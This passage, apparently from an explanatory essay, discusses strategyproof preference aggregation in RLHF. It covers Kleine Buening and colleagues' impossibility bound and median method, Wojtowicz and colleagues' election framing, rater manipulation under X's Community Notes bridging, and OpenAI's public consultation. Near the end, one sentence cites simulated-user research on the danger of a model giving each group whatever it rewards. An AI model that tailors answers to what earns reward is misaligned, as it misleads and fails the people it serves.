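If OpenAI had promised to follow the rankings automatically, some participants might have had a reason to rank dishonestly. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what preference training would lose if it were made strategyproof.

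They assume that each rater values an answer by adding up its features, weighted by how much each one matters to that rater. They prove that existing methods can perform almost arbitrarily badly if even one rater is dishonest. In their example, a rater who disagrees with all the others gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

Preventing this can be just as costly. With $k$ raters, the researchers prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method satisfies

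$$\frac{\text{average benefit to raters}}{\text{best possible average benefit}} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

Suppose ten people each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else. An eleventh answer is a compromise worth 0.99 to everyone. A rule that always follows one chosen person gives nobody a reason to lie, but it produces an average benefit of 0.1, while the compromise would produce 0.99.

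The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. When there are more than two possible outcomes, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed outcomes. Following one voter can sacrifice everyone else's interests, while choosing between two fixed outcomes can exclude the outcome everybody wants.

This limit describes the worst case and doesn't predict how a typical chatbot will behave. If raters mostly agree, following any one of them could serve the others well. An and Du caution that such theorems can be too pessimistic, because they rule out methods that might work well on realistic data.

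Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a partial solution, which estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median (the middle value) for each feature. If five people's weights are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, both the mean and the median are 4. If the last person claims 600 instead of 6, the mean jumps to about 123 but the median stays at 4. The method also accounts for uncertainty by choosing the option that does best under cautious estimates.

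The incentive to lie then shrinks as each rater supplies more data, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and judgments grow. But this only works if the developer can adjust the features independently and has varied judgments from each person. Ordinary chatbot users rarely click a rating button, so they wouldn't provide enough judgments.

In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues showed more generally how training a model resembles holding an election. They summarize a model's decisions with a list of numbers, $\psi$, which records how much of each feature the decisions deliver compared with choosing at random. If $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ values those features, that person's benefit is

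$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi.$$

For example, if someone gives two features weights of 2 and 1, and the model delivers 0.1 of the first and 0.3 of the second, the benefit is $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. The researchers prove that the achievable values of $\psi$ form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. They also prove a limit on its size:

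$$\|\psi\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\alpha\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is the difference in features between the two options in a decision. A model can't deliver large benefits if the options it chooses between are nearly the same. Within that limit, choosing how to train the model amounts to choosing a point in the set, so a developer can apply existing theories of voting.

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two strategyproof rules of this kind. A developer can hold a separate vote on each decision, counting only which option people prefer, or pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. The trade-off applies to both. Separate votes ignore how strongly people feel, so the students who need information about Pell Grants would still lose. Following a random person's preferences would not produce the compromise in the example above, because it is nobody's favorite.

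X faces a related problem. Because a decision about one note has only two outcomes, an ordinary majority vote would give nobody a reason to lie. But under bridging, people's past ratings affect how their next ones count. Someone on the left could imitate right-wing raters on notes they don't care about, then supply what looks like support from the right for a note that matters to them. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that X's model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and propose a version meant to resist manipulation better.

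### Why a chatbot can't simply copy Community Notes

X can respond to unresolved disagreement by showing no note. The misleading post stays up without a correction, which can hurt people who believe it, but the company avoids publishing a note that one side rejects. A chatbot has to respond to the person using it, and even a refusal favors those who think it should refuse. Bridging could help a developer find answers that opposing groups accept, but the developer still needs a default for cases where no such answer exists.

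OpenAI's consultation left that choice with the company, which could act without waiting for opponents to agree. X gave its raters a veto over individual notes, which delays notes and blocks them on some of the subjects where corrections matter most. OpenAI could give the public a similar veto over selected rules, for instance by requiring support from several groups before changing them. But such a veto would protect the existing rules, which OpenAI wrote.

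OpenAI has suggested that future versions could have several defaults for people with different values. That would reduce the need for one answer to suit everyone, but it would not settle conflicts between users and people outside the conversation. Williams and Carroll's work with simulated users also shows the danger of giving each group whatever it rewards. The developer would still have to decide which differences to accommodate and which limits apply to everyone.
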